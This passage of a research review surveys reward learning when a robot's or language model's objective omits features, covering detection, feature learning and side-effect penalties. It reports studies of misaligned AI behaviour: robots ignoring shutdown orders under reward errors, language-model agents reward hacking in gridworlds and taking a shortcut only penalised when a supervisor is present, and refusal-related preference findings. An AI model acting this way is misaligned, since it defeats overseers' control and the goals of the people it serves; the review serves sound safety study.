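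Milli and colleagues found that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be, while unnecessary ones make it more obedient. A robot with unnecessary features still did better than one that always obeyed, but a robot with missing features could do worse. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for the robot to detect that it is missing a feature. Suppose the robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the person's orders so far most probable. They prove that, with a suitable limit on the size of the weights, this robot obeys the first order whenever some weights could make that order the best action. A robot that would repeatedly disobey first orders is therefore probably missing a feature, and should obey more.

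Disobedience matters most when the order is to shut down. Hadfield-Menell and others had argued that a robot uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because the order is evidence that it is about to do something harmful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show how an error in the reward function can remove this reason. In one game, a safe action is worth 1 point and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. The robot normally learns this from her orders, but 10% of the time its reward function has a sign error, and it computes 54 instead of −50. Both values it considers for the risky action, 2 and 54, are then better than 1, so it takes that action whatever she orders. The error and the −50 case occur together in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points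 and makes it negative whatever the person does.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, since the faulty robot ignores that too. When Carey hard-codes the robot to obey the instruction, the person can get an average of 0.9 points. But if the robot can avoid the situation where the person can give the instruction, the average becomes negative again.

Carey models a sign error rather than a missing feature, but argues that many other errors could have the same effect. A robot's uncertainty would keep it obedient only if it covered everything that could matter. The coffee robot is uncertain about the laptop but has no hypotheses about the person's face.

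### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

The robot therefore needs a way to recognise that none of its hypotheses explains what a person did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* proposes one, based on the usual model of a person who mostly chooses good paths:

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β w·φ(ξ))

Here ξ is the path she chooses, φ(ξ) gives its feature totals, and β measures how closely her choices follow the reward. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very high she nearly always chooses the best path. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates β and the weights together. It considers only sets of weights with the same overall size, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. If her behaviour looks close to random under every set of weights, she may well be pursuing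 something that isn't on the list.

For example, suppose the coffee robot can take three paths and considers two candidate rewards. One gives −1 per metre travelled, and the other gives −1 per second spent above the laptop.

| Path | Length | Time above the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 metres | 3 seconds |
| Around the laptop | 3 metres | 0 seconds |
| Around the person's face | 4 metres | 3 seconds |

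The person pushes the arm onto the path around her face. The length candidate ranks this path last, and the laptop candidate ranks it joint last. Under each candidate, the probability that she would choose it is:

| β | Only length matters | Only the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.24% | 0.012% |

If β is fixed at 3, the robot compares 0.24% with 0.012% and becomes 95% confident that the person cares only about length, even though she chose the longest path. If the robot also estimates β, starting with equal probabilities for all six combinations in the table, it becomes 83% confident that β is zero, and its probabilities for the two candidates move only from 50–50 to 53–47. It has learned almost nothing about the weights, but it has good reason to doubt its features. If she had chosen the path around the laptop, the probability of the laptop candidate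 would have risen to 78%, and the most probable value of β would have been 3.

The robot can signal a problem when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold under every candidate. Its next step should depend on the setting. A robot that shares a task with a person might stop and ask what she meant. The researchers suggest that an assistive robot could instead discard a correction it can't explain and continue its task. This is much riskier if the correction was about something important.

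### Tests on a robot arm

The researchers tried this on a seven-jointed robot arm that moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance to the table and distance from the laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand in each of four scenarios.

When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident in the right feature. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low under every set of weights. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered β further.

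The other two scenarios exposed weaknesses. In the first, people started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop. Like the robot in the coffee example, this one confidently concluded that these people were avoiding the laptop. Other people's paths clearly ignored the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence. In the second, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but that feature gave the highest reward for moving the cup straight down to the table and keeping it there, while most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at the task, and the right feature stood out only when all 12 were combined.

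A robot that responds to a push while it is moving needs a faster estimate. The researchers compare the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the features in the same way:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here, u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest push that would have had the same effect on the features, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is how much people dislike effort. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 10. If a push of 9.9 would have had the same effect, she wasted very little effort. If a push of 2 would have been enough, β̂ is about 48 times lower than in the first case, which suggests that most of her push was aimed at something other than those features. The robot then adjusts its weights only to the extent that its features probably explain the push.

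Twelve more people tested this live. The arm carried a cup too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and they pushed it to correct it. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to what people had asked for than fixing β did. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes when β was estimated, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding how they wanted it done. Although the robot avoided learning the wrong thing from their pushes, it still lacked the feature it needed to learn what they wanted.

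### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) let the person supply the missing feature. When β falls below the threshold, the robot asks her for feature traces, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, she places the arm above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

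The new feature is a neural network that takes the raw state and returns a number between 0 and 1. During training, the network compares pairs of states from the same trace. The model gives the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′ as:

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

Training adjusts the network so that earlier states in a trace are likely to score higher than later ones. It also pushes all the traces toward similar starting values and similar final values. Each trace provides many comparisons. Traces in the first experiments averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces provide 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 from matching their starts and ends.

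The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it could not explain. It compares its planned path with the path the push would have produced, and changes the weight according to how much the new feature differs between them. If the push moved the cup away from the person's face, the robot begins to penalize closeness to her face.

This enlarges the hypothesis space without anyone having to write a formula for the new feature. Bobu and colleagues' robot also learns the feature's weight from the push that prompted the lesson, which avoids the flaw in He and Dragan's method, where the robot can wrongly infer that a designer doesn't care about a feature because the designer didn't mention it earlier.

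An expert first taught a real robot arm six features, including the distance to a laptop, the angle of a cup and the space people like to keep around them. With 10 traces, the network learned most of them well. It learned only the general shape of the most complex one, which penalised hitting either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. Bobu and colleagues also compared their method with a neural network that learned a whole reward from demonstrations. Their method's rewards were closer to the true ones at every amount of data tested, up to 10 traces or demonstrations.

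The raw state included both the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand, and the network unexpectedly learned misleading correlations between them. The researchers therefore trained each feature on positions alone or on orientation alone. To make that choice, someone had to know roughly what the feature was about before the robot learned it.

In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by moving a simulated arm with a cursor, because the COVID-19 pandemic ruled out work with the real robot. The features they taught were much closer to the truth than an untrained network's, and not significantly worse than an expert's. Rewards built from these features also beat those the other method learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

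These results support the teaching method but not the whole process. Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to teach, and the visualisation in the practice round showed them what a finished feature looked like. In real use, a person would have to work out what she had been trying to correct. Bobu and colleagues think it fair to assume that someone who has just made a correction knows this. They also admit that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract for people to know how to teach it.

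### Neglected features on a known list

When a robot has the right feature but too little information about its weight, a single β for the whole demonstration is too coarse. The attention level that Merker and colleagues give each feature amounts to a separate β for it. Their first paper finds neglected features by how much they vary, but what counts as a lot of variation depends on the feature, so the robot needs a standard of comparison. It gets one in three steps:

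1. It simulates trajectories that try to optimise the feature and others that ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each group.
2. It compares the variation in the person's demonstrations with both groups.
3. It picks the set of neglected features that best explains the whole pattern, using a language model's judgement of which features are relevant as its prior.

Suppose the variation in laptop distance is eight times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if she paid attention to it. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 89% confident that she ignored it. It then names that feature when it asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives a high β to the features it named and a low β to the rest.

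In a test on a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. In the first, the robot asked for help without explanation. In the second, it first showed the movement it would make, and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale from 0 to 1, naming the feature improved the robot's reward by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

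Most of this difference seems to come from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. Without that weighting, naming the feature made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming a feature may therefore help mainly by telling the robot what the person was attending to.

In the condition where people watched the robot's movement, they often misidentified which feature it had neglected, even though the researchers had told everyone the four that mattered and reminded them before each condition. If people find it hard to pick a neglected feature out of four, they may find it harder to identify one that nobody has listed.

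In the second paper, people choose between trajectories instead, which takes less physical effort. Merker and colleagues again had the robot explain which feature it was uncertain about. The robot starts afresh on the neglected features, keeps what it has learned about the well-taught ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero. Averaged over 20 simulated settings, this method did 13.0% better than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten.

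In a study with 12 people, the revised starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who had given demonstrations. But drawing attention to one feature can limit what the robot learns. In the simulations, a person who attends only to the distance from the laptop gives no information about how to trade that distance off against everything else. When only one feature had been neglected, the robot's performance peaked early and then declined. One participant in the study also said they were unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

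The variance test cannot detect a feature missing from the candidate list, because the robot can only calculate the variance of quantities it already measures. Merker and colleagues note that the candidates could come from a designer, from feature learning or from a language model. In the main simulations, the researchers wrote the features themselves and used the language model to identify irrelevant ones, which is a different task from proposing new ones. The second paper also takes the division into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant features as given, and in its user study the researchers supplied the correct division. If a language model wrongly labeled a feature irrelevant, the robot would assume that people don't care about it.

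### Resignations as corrections

The imagined 1970 staffing system needed to detect something that wasn't on its list of features, and β could have helped. A resignation or a transfer request is a kind of correction. Suppose that, on the listed features, staying in a post is worth 3 points more to a typist than leaving it. If one typist in ten leaves each year, the best estimate of β is 0.73. In an office where six in ten leave, the best estimate is zero, because any positive β predicts that most typists will stay. The system could flag that office for its low β, even though it has no concept of harassment and nobody there has a word for it.

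But β is also zero for a typist who chooses at random, so a personnel manager who believed that young women left jobs on a whim would have seen nothing wrong with that value. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* acknowledges that the method can't tell a missing feature from a faulty model of how people choose, and that it may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. The direction of the unexplained choices, which β alone doesn't record, would be better evidence. Random errors should lead typists into a given office about as often as out of it, whereas typists who are avoiding a particular supervisor all move away from that supervisor's office.

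How the system responds to a low β matters as much as the estimate. If it discarded what it couldn't explain, it would ignore the resignations and keep sending women to the same office. Similarly, Carmita Wood was denied unemployment benefits after she gave her reasons for quitting as personal. If the system stopped and asked, it might learn from women who could explain the problem but had never had the chance.

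Sometimes β would be high for the wrong reason. Kate Harps's boss began to criticise her typing after she stopped going out with him, so a system with access to his ratings could attribute her transfer to poor work. Milli and colleagues recommend extra features because they keep a robot obedient, but extra features also make this kind of mistake more likely, because there is a greater chance that some wrong combination will fit what people do. With enough details of lighting, pay and commuting on file, the system could probably find an explanation for almost any resignation, and it would then have less evidence that anything was missing. More varied evidence helps, because one wrong explanation is less likely to fit all of it.

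Feature traces have an advantage here because the person only has to put states in order, not name the feature. Someone who feels uneasy near a robot arm could move it from where she feels worst to where she feels fine, without being able to say what bothers her. A typist might similarly rank the offices she had worked in, but a ranking from worst to best would combine pay, lighting and the supervisor's behaviour in a single score, which is closer to a reward than to a feature. To teach the missing feature separately, she would have to rank the offices by that feature alone, so she would already need to be able to tell it apart from the others. The system's records would also have to contain something that varied with it, such as the supervisor's name.

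In the strict version of the case, the process might never start. Connie Korbel could not remember a job without harassment, so she had no better office to put at the other end of a trace. If women expected harassment everywhere, they would have had little reason to change offices to avoid it. They would then have chosen jobs by pay, hours and commuting, much as the system predicted, and β would have stayed high.

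## Language models that suggest what the designer left out

A robot that estimates β can detect that its features explain a person's behaviour badly, but it still needs someone to teach it the missing feature. A language model could suggest that feature from its training text. People have written a great deal about keeping hot drinks away from laptops and faces, for example, so a language model may well suggest this if the designer forgot it.

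### Proposing one feature at a time

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, built an early system of this kind, which they named ALGAE. It starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features to a few human demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning.
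2. Plan the path that scores highest with those weights.
3. Compare that path with a demonstration, and stop if the two are close enough.
4. Otherwise, show both paths to a language model, ask for one feature that explains the difference, and ask for code that computes it.

In the coffee example, the person guides the cup around her face, while the robot's planned path goes straight past it. Given both paths and a description of the scene, the language model might propose the distance between the cup and the person as a missing feature. The demonstrations then determine that feature's weight, so the language model doesn't have to guess how much she cares about it.

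Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the language model and tested the system on three small grid worlds and a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. They removed one relevant feature at a time, then checked whether the learned reward still worked in new layouts. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst. These are some of the results when the goal had moved:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | GPT-4o writes features and weights | GPT-4o writes features only | Learning from the raw state | Random path |
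|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to the person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the raw state did about as badly as choosing a path at random. When GPT-4o wrote all the features at once, without seeing a demonstration, it tended to include many irrelevant ones. ALGAE outperformed GPT-4o's own attempts by the most on the distance to the laptop. On the distance to the person, the case closest to the coffee robot's mistake, ALGAE did no better than GPT-4o's own guess at the reward.

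The system also worked on a real four-legged robot with an arm, which learned from three demonstrations per task. In one task it had to raise a watering can to a suitable height above a plant pot. ALGAE's lead over GPT-4o's own rewards was larger on the robot than in simulation, because GPT-4o added features for every object in the cluttered room.

These experiments don't test the hardest part of the loop, which is detecting that a feature is missing. In step 3, Peng and colleagues compared the two paths using the true features, including the missing one. They suggest that a person could make this judgement in real use. The prompts also helped. The one for the robot arm listed only two objects, a person and a laptop, and described the cup as fragile and likely to slip. It also limited GPT-4o to features that code could compute from positions in the scene. ALGAE can therefore find a feature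 for an unlabelled consideration, but not for one that the sensors miss. Peng and colleagues add that it works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants.

A loop like this also needs a check that doesn't come from the language model. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tried a loop without one to look for cheating in records of AI agents at work. Their program sorted the records into clusters, a language model named each cluster, and the names became extra labels for the next round of training. The final clusters had almost no relation to which agents had cheated, and the names were products of the naming prompt. ALGAE at least checks the language model's suggestions against the demonstrations.

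### Reward models that have no feature list

Chatbot developers rarely write a feature list. Instead, they train a neural network, called a reward model, on people's choices between responses. This means no designer can forget a feature, but the network still receives only the text, so it has to give a response a single score even when two people judge it differently because of their circumstances.

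Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is absent from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants and asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

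Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. On average, mentioning it is worth −0.8 + 4 = 3.2 points per user. But users prefer the reply that leaves it out in 80% of comparisons, and the standard formula fits that figure by scoring the omission ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher. The reward model therefore ranks the two replies in the wrong order, and collecting more comparisons from the same users won't correct it.

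Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that averages an option's chance of beating each of the others, so it records how often people prefer something but not by how much. The result agrees with average utility when the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. Otherwise it can go wrong even if most comparisons favour the better option of every pair, as in this example from their proof:

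| Option | Value in 60% of cases | In the next 30% | In the last 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

The Borda count here gives each option half a win against itself. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and has more than twice B's average value, but B still ranks first because it beats C more often than A does.

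No method can solve the problem in general using only the same comparisons. For example, one option might be worth 0 to every user, while a second is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If the second were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. Users would split their votes evenly in both cases, so the votes alone can't show whether the second option does more good than harm.

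A reward model can at least show where hidden context matters. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the network gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They then calculate how much of the variation in scores the text accounts for:

r² = variance between responses / (variance between responses + average variance within a response)

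A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something the text doesn't show. The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons in which raters judged some chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for a network trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two sets without marking which was which.

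In the original data, the prompts themselves largely revealed which standard the raters were using. GPT-3.5 was therefore used to relabel half the comparisons by the opposite standard, to strengthen the hidden context and get a clear test.

A system can also use the range of scores to be cautious. Suppose a harmful but helpful response has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while a refusal has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest 1% fall below −5.0 for the harmful response and below −0.2 for the refusal, so a cautious system picks the refusal. On 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the unsafe response higher 25% of the time. The better of the two cautious versions did so 13% of the time, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

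Like a low β, a low r² doesn't identify the missing factor, and careless raters can also lower r². Because r² depends on disagreement, it can't reveal a consideration that no rater responds to. Such a consideration adds nothing to the variance, so the reward model's measured confidence is the same without it.

### Finding the features in people's choices

Other researchers start from the choices and infer features that nobody listed. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model read preference data and write general principles that would explain it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues first find patterns in the data and then get descriptions of them in words.

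Their method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, reduces the difference to 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another language model uses that description to label up to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels match its actual values well enough. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices:

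P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·z + c·d)))

Here z is the feature's value, d is the difference in length, and b is the effect of interest. Including d keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for something else.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven sets of human feedback. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also compared the features with raters' written explanations of their choices. The method had not used these explanations, but at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

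Some of the effects were ones that a developer might not have thought to look for:

| Feedback data | Feature of the response | Change in chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
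| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |

Many of the refusals on LMArena were correct responses to toxic requests, but users mostly voted for the chatbot that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores stayed about the same. *Inverse Constitutional AI*'s method did not detect the users' preference against refusals, and it found fewer statistically significant preferences overall.

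The sustainability feature is correct, but it can mislead by suggesting that the raters disliked environmentalism. Most of them (75%) described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and after reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. A reward model that learned the pattern might give low scores to environmental advice where people need it. Movva and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a starting point for investigation, and caution that their features correlate with people's choices without necessarily causing them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) deals with expressing a preference model's inferences in ordinary language and letting people edit them.

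The autoencoder can pick out a pattern before anyone has a word for it, but if the language model can't describe the pattern accurately, the feature fails the check on the descriptions and is excluded from the analysis. The check guards against invented names like the ones that spoiled Belenky and colleagues' loop, but it could also remove features that reflect considerations nobody can yet explain. A researcher interested in such considerations could set aside the features that fail the check for people to examine.

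### Inferring what a trained model is aiming for

Feedback data record what people chose, but a model trained on them may learn something else. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over the objectives that would explain a trained language model's behaviour. They pair its responses with those of the same model before that training, and treat the trained model's response as the preferred one in each pair. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal representation of the text, and Bayesian inference gives a mean and a variance for each weight.

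The researchers trained language models to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward, so that they could check the inferred reward against a known one. The models, which ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings. The inferred reward clearly separated toxic from non-toxic text, and did so better for larger models. In a second, harder test on helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the trained model's response about 73% of the time.

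Bou and colleagues added the data in five rounds, and the range of plausible weights narrowed each time. They also trained new models on the average inferred reward. After only one round of data, the model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text, so a reward that fits the evidence can still be too uncertain to optimise safely. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier itself.

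The variance was also larger for text less like the training data, with a correlation of 0.99. High variance is therefore a useful warning, but the correlation follows partly from the method. The variance of a weighted sum is a sum of squared feature values, so it grows whenever those values become extreme. Text with ordinary feature values will not trigger the warning, even if it differs from the training data in a way people care about.

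The range of weights can be narrow even when the objective is incomplete. In one comparison, working in several rounds produced a far narrower range than a single round, with about the same accuracy. More data can rule out other weights for the existing features, but it can't add a feature that the network's representation lacks. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a poor representation can hide part of what the model is doing.

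### Language-model agents with an incomplete reward

A language model that can name a missing consideration may still ignore it when it acts. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* using the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In some of the games, the agent receives one score as its reward, while a second, hidden score also reflects what the designers wanted. In a box-pushing game, for instance, the hidden score accounts for whether the agent makes changes it can't undo.

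Four language models from 2025 played text versions of the games. The prompt gave them the grid and the available moves, but no goal or safety rule. In the box-pushing game, every model's hidden score was 6 to 10 points below its observed reward, out of a maximum of about 45. The gap was larger in a game where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut either way. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13.

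In a boat race, one model did infer the goal that the reward left out. The designers wanted complete laps, but they rewarded crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile to collect the reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out from the grid that it should complete laps, and its hidden score was 48. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related model that doesn't reason at length, scored −9, and reached only 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps.

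Good behaviour did not always come from understanding, though. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on a game about accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect. From the score alone, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that it respected human control.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models played badly and had no comparable gap between the observed reward and the hidden score. After training on the boat race, the two largest had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Both found the single-tile trick immediately and never tried a full lap, so the training had no better behaviour to reinforce. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the problem in the supervisor game but didn't prevent it. Neither a longer memory nor more precise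 credit for individual moves helped.

These are toy games, and newer models may do better. Still, the result favours adding the language model's suggestions to the reward, as systems like ALGAE do, over training a knowledgeable model on an incomplete reward and hoping its knowledge will fill the gap.

### When the concept isn't in the text

A designer who asked a present-day language model what the 1970 staffing system's features left out would probably see sexual harassment near the top of the list. The model could suggest it because people have written about it under that name since 1975. Text up to 1970 might include scattered accounts, in novels or letters, of what some supervisors did, and a model trained only on that text might conceivably connect them. But if the system queried that model about why a typist had left a well-paid post, the model could more easily give the explanations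 that employers of the time wrote down, such as marriage or temperament. The system could compute a feature for marital status from its files, and if that feature happened to predict some resignations, the check against behaviour would seem to confirm the explanation.

Preference data can also reveal what the designer left out, because people's choices can reflect something before anyone has described it. Suppose many typists turned down posts under one professor. A method like Movva and colleagues' could find a feature that separates those posts from the rest, and a language model might describe it as "works in the nuclear physics laboratory". That description is accurate enough to pass the check. The system could then stop sending women to the laboratory, even though it has no representation of what was wrong there.

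The feature would indicate harassment only as long as the two occurred together. If the professor moved to another department, the system would send typists to him there and keep them out of a laboratory that had become safe. The system's recommendations would also depend on whose choices it counted. If a post suited four in five employees slightly better but badly harmed the fifth, the system would recommend it, by the same arithmetic as in the Pell Grant example.

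In the strict version of the case, there may be no pattern to find. Movva and colleagues point out that feedback can't measure a preference about something if the two options never differ on it. For a woman like Connie Korbel, both posts in every pair would have involved harassment, so the reward model and its uncertainty would both have left it out.

More varied options could change that. Movva and colleagues suggest checking how the options differ before paying anyone to compare them. They found that the Community Alignment dataset varies more in topic than PRISM, probably because its creators asked one language model for responses with diverse values. This works for differences that somebody can ask for, but a staffing system would have had to offer posts without harassment before anyone knew to request them, perhaps by including a few offices that women ran. A typist who tried one of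 those offices might have stayed there for less pay, and her choice would have been evidence even if she couldn't give a reason.

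## Penalties for side effects that need no list of harms

People and language models can name some of what a designer left out, but not everything an agent might damage. A designer could instead penalise the agent for changing the world in general, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy keeps unlisted attributes unchanged. But almost any action changes something, so the designer has to decide which changes matter. The best-known penalties measure how much an action alters what the agent could do afterwards.

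### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two tasks. A robot crossing a room can break a vase to save a little time, while a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Neither robot can undo the damage, so a ban on irreversible changes would also rule out the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward instead:

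total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state that s is compared with. The function d measures how much worse s is than the baseline, and β sets the weight of this penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the time saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

For d, they use relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

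d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. In a world without chance events, R(s; x) is γᴺ, where N is the fewest steps the agent needs to get from s to x, or 0 if it can't get there. The discount γ is at most 1. When γ equals 1, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach from s and 0 for the rest.

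For example, suppose a robot is in a room two cells deep and four cells wide, with a box against the back wall. The robot can push the box but can't pull it, so the box only slides along the wall. The cells along the wall are numbered 1 to 4. If the robot pushes the box from cell 2 to cell 3, it can walk round the front and push the box back, but if it pushes the box on into cell 4, a corner, the box stays there for good.

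The box can be in any of 4 cells and the robot in any of the other 7, which makes 28 states. While the box is in cell 2 or 3, the robot can reach all 28. Once the box is in a corner, the robot can reach only 7 of them. If the baseline is the state without the push and γ is 1, pushing the box into a corner has a penalty of 21/28 = 0.75, and pushing it from cell 2 to cell 3 has a penalty of 0.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

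AUP reward = r(s, a) − λ × PENALTY / SCALE

PENALTY = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the state before the action, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value of a under auxiliary reward i, which is the highest total of that reward the agent could expect after taking a. Dividing by SCALE stops the penalty from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

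Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and the box in cell 3. There are three auxiliary rewards, each worth 1 point per step while its condition holds, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%:

| Condition | Q if the robot waits | Q if it pushes the box into the corner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box is in cell 2 | 94.1 | 0 | 94.1 |
| The box is in cell 4 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| The robot is in the front left cell | 97.0 | 96.1 | 1.0 |

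The changes add up to about 96, and the values for waiting add up to about 289. Dividing the first by the second gives a penalty of 0.33 before weighting. The same calculation gives only 0.02 for pushing the box from cell 2 to cell 3. Both methods discourage the robot from trapping the box, although neither formula has a term for boxes or corners.

### What to compare the world with

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for every change, including those it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can't restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the dish, so it takes the dish off the belt first, even though its task has nothing to do with sushi. They call this interference.

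The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But if the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that is about to drop it, the baseline causes a problem. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays whole. It can collect the reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting.

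The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and has no reason to undo it. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the breakage adds no penalty. To catch such effects, researchers simulate what follows from the action and from doing nothing, with the agent idle afterward in both cases, and compare the results.

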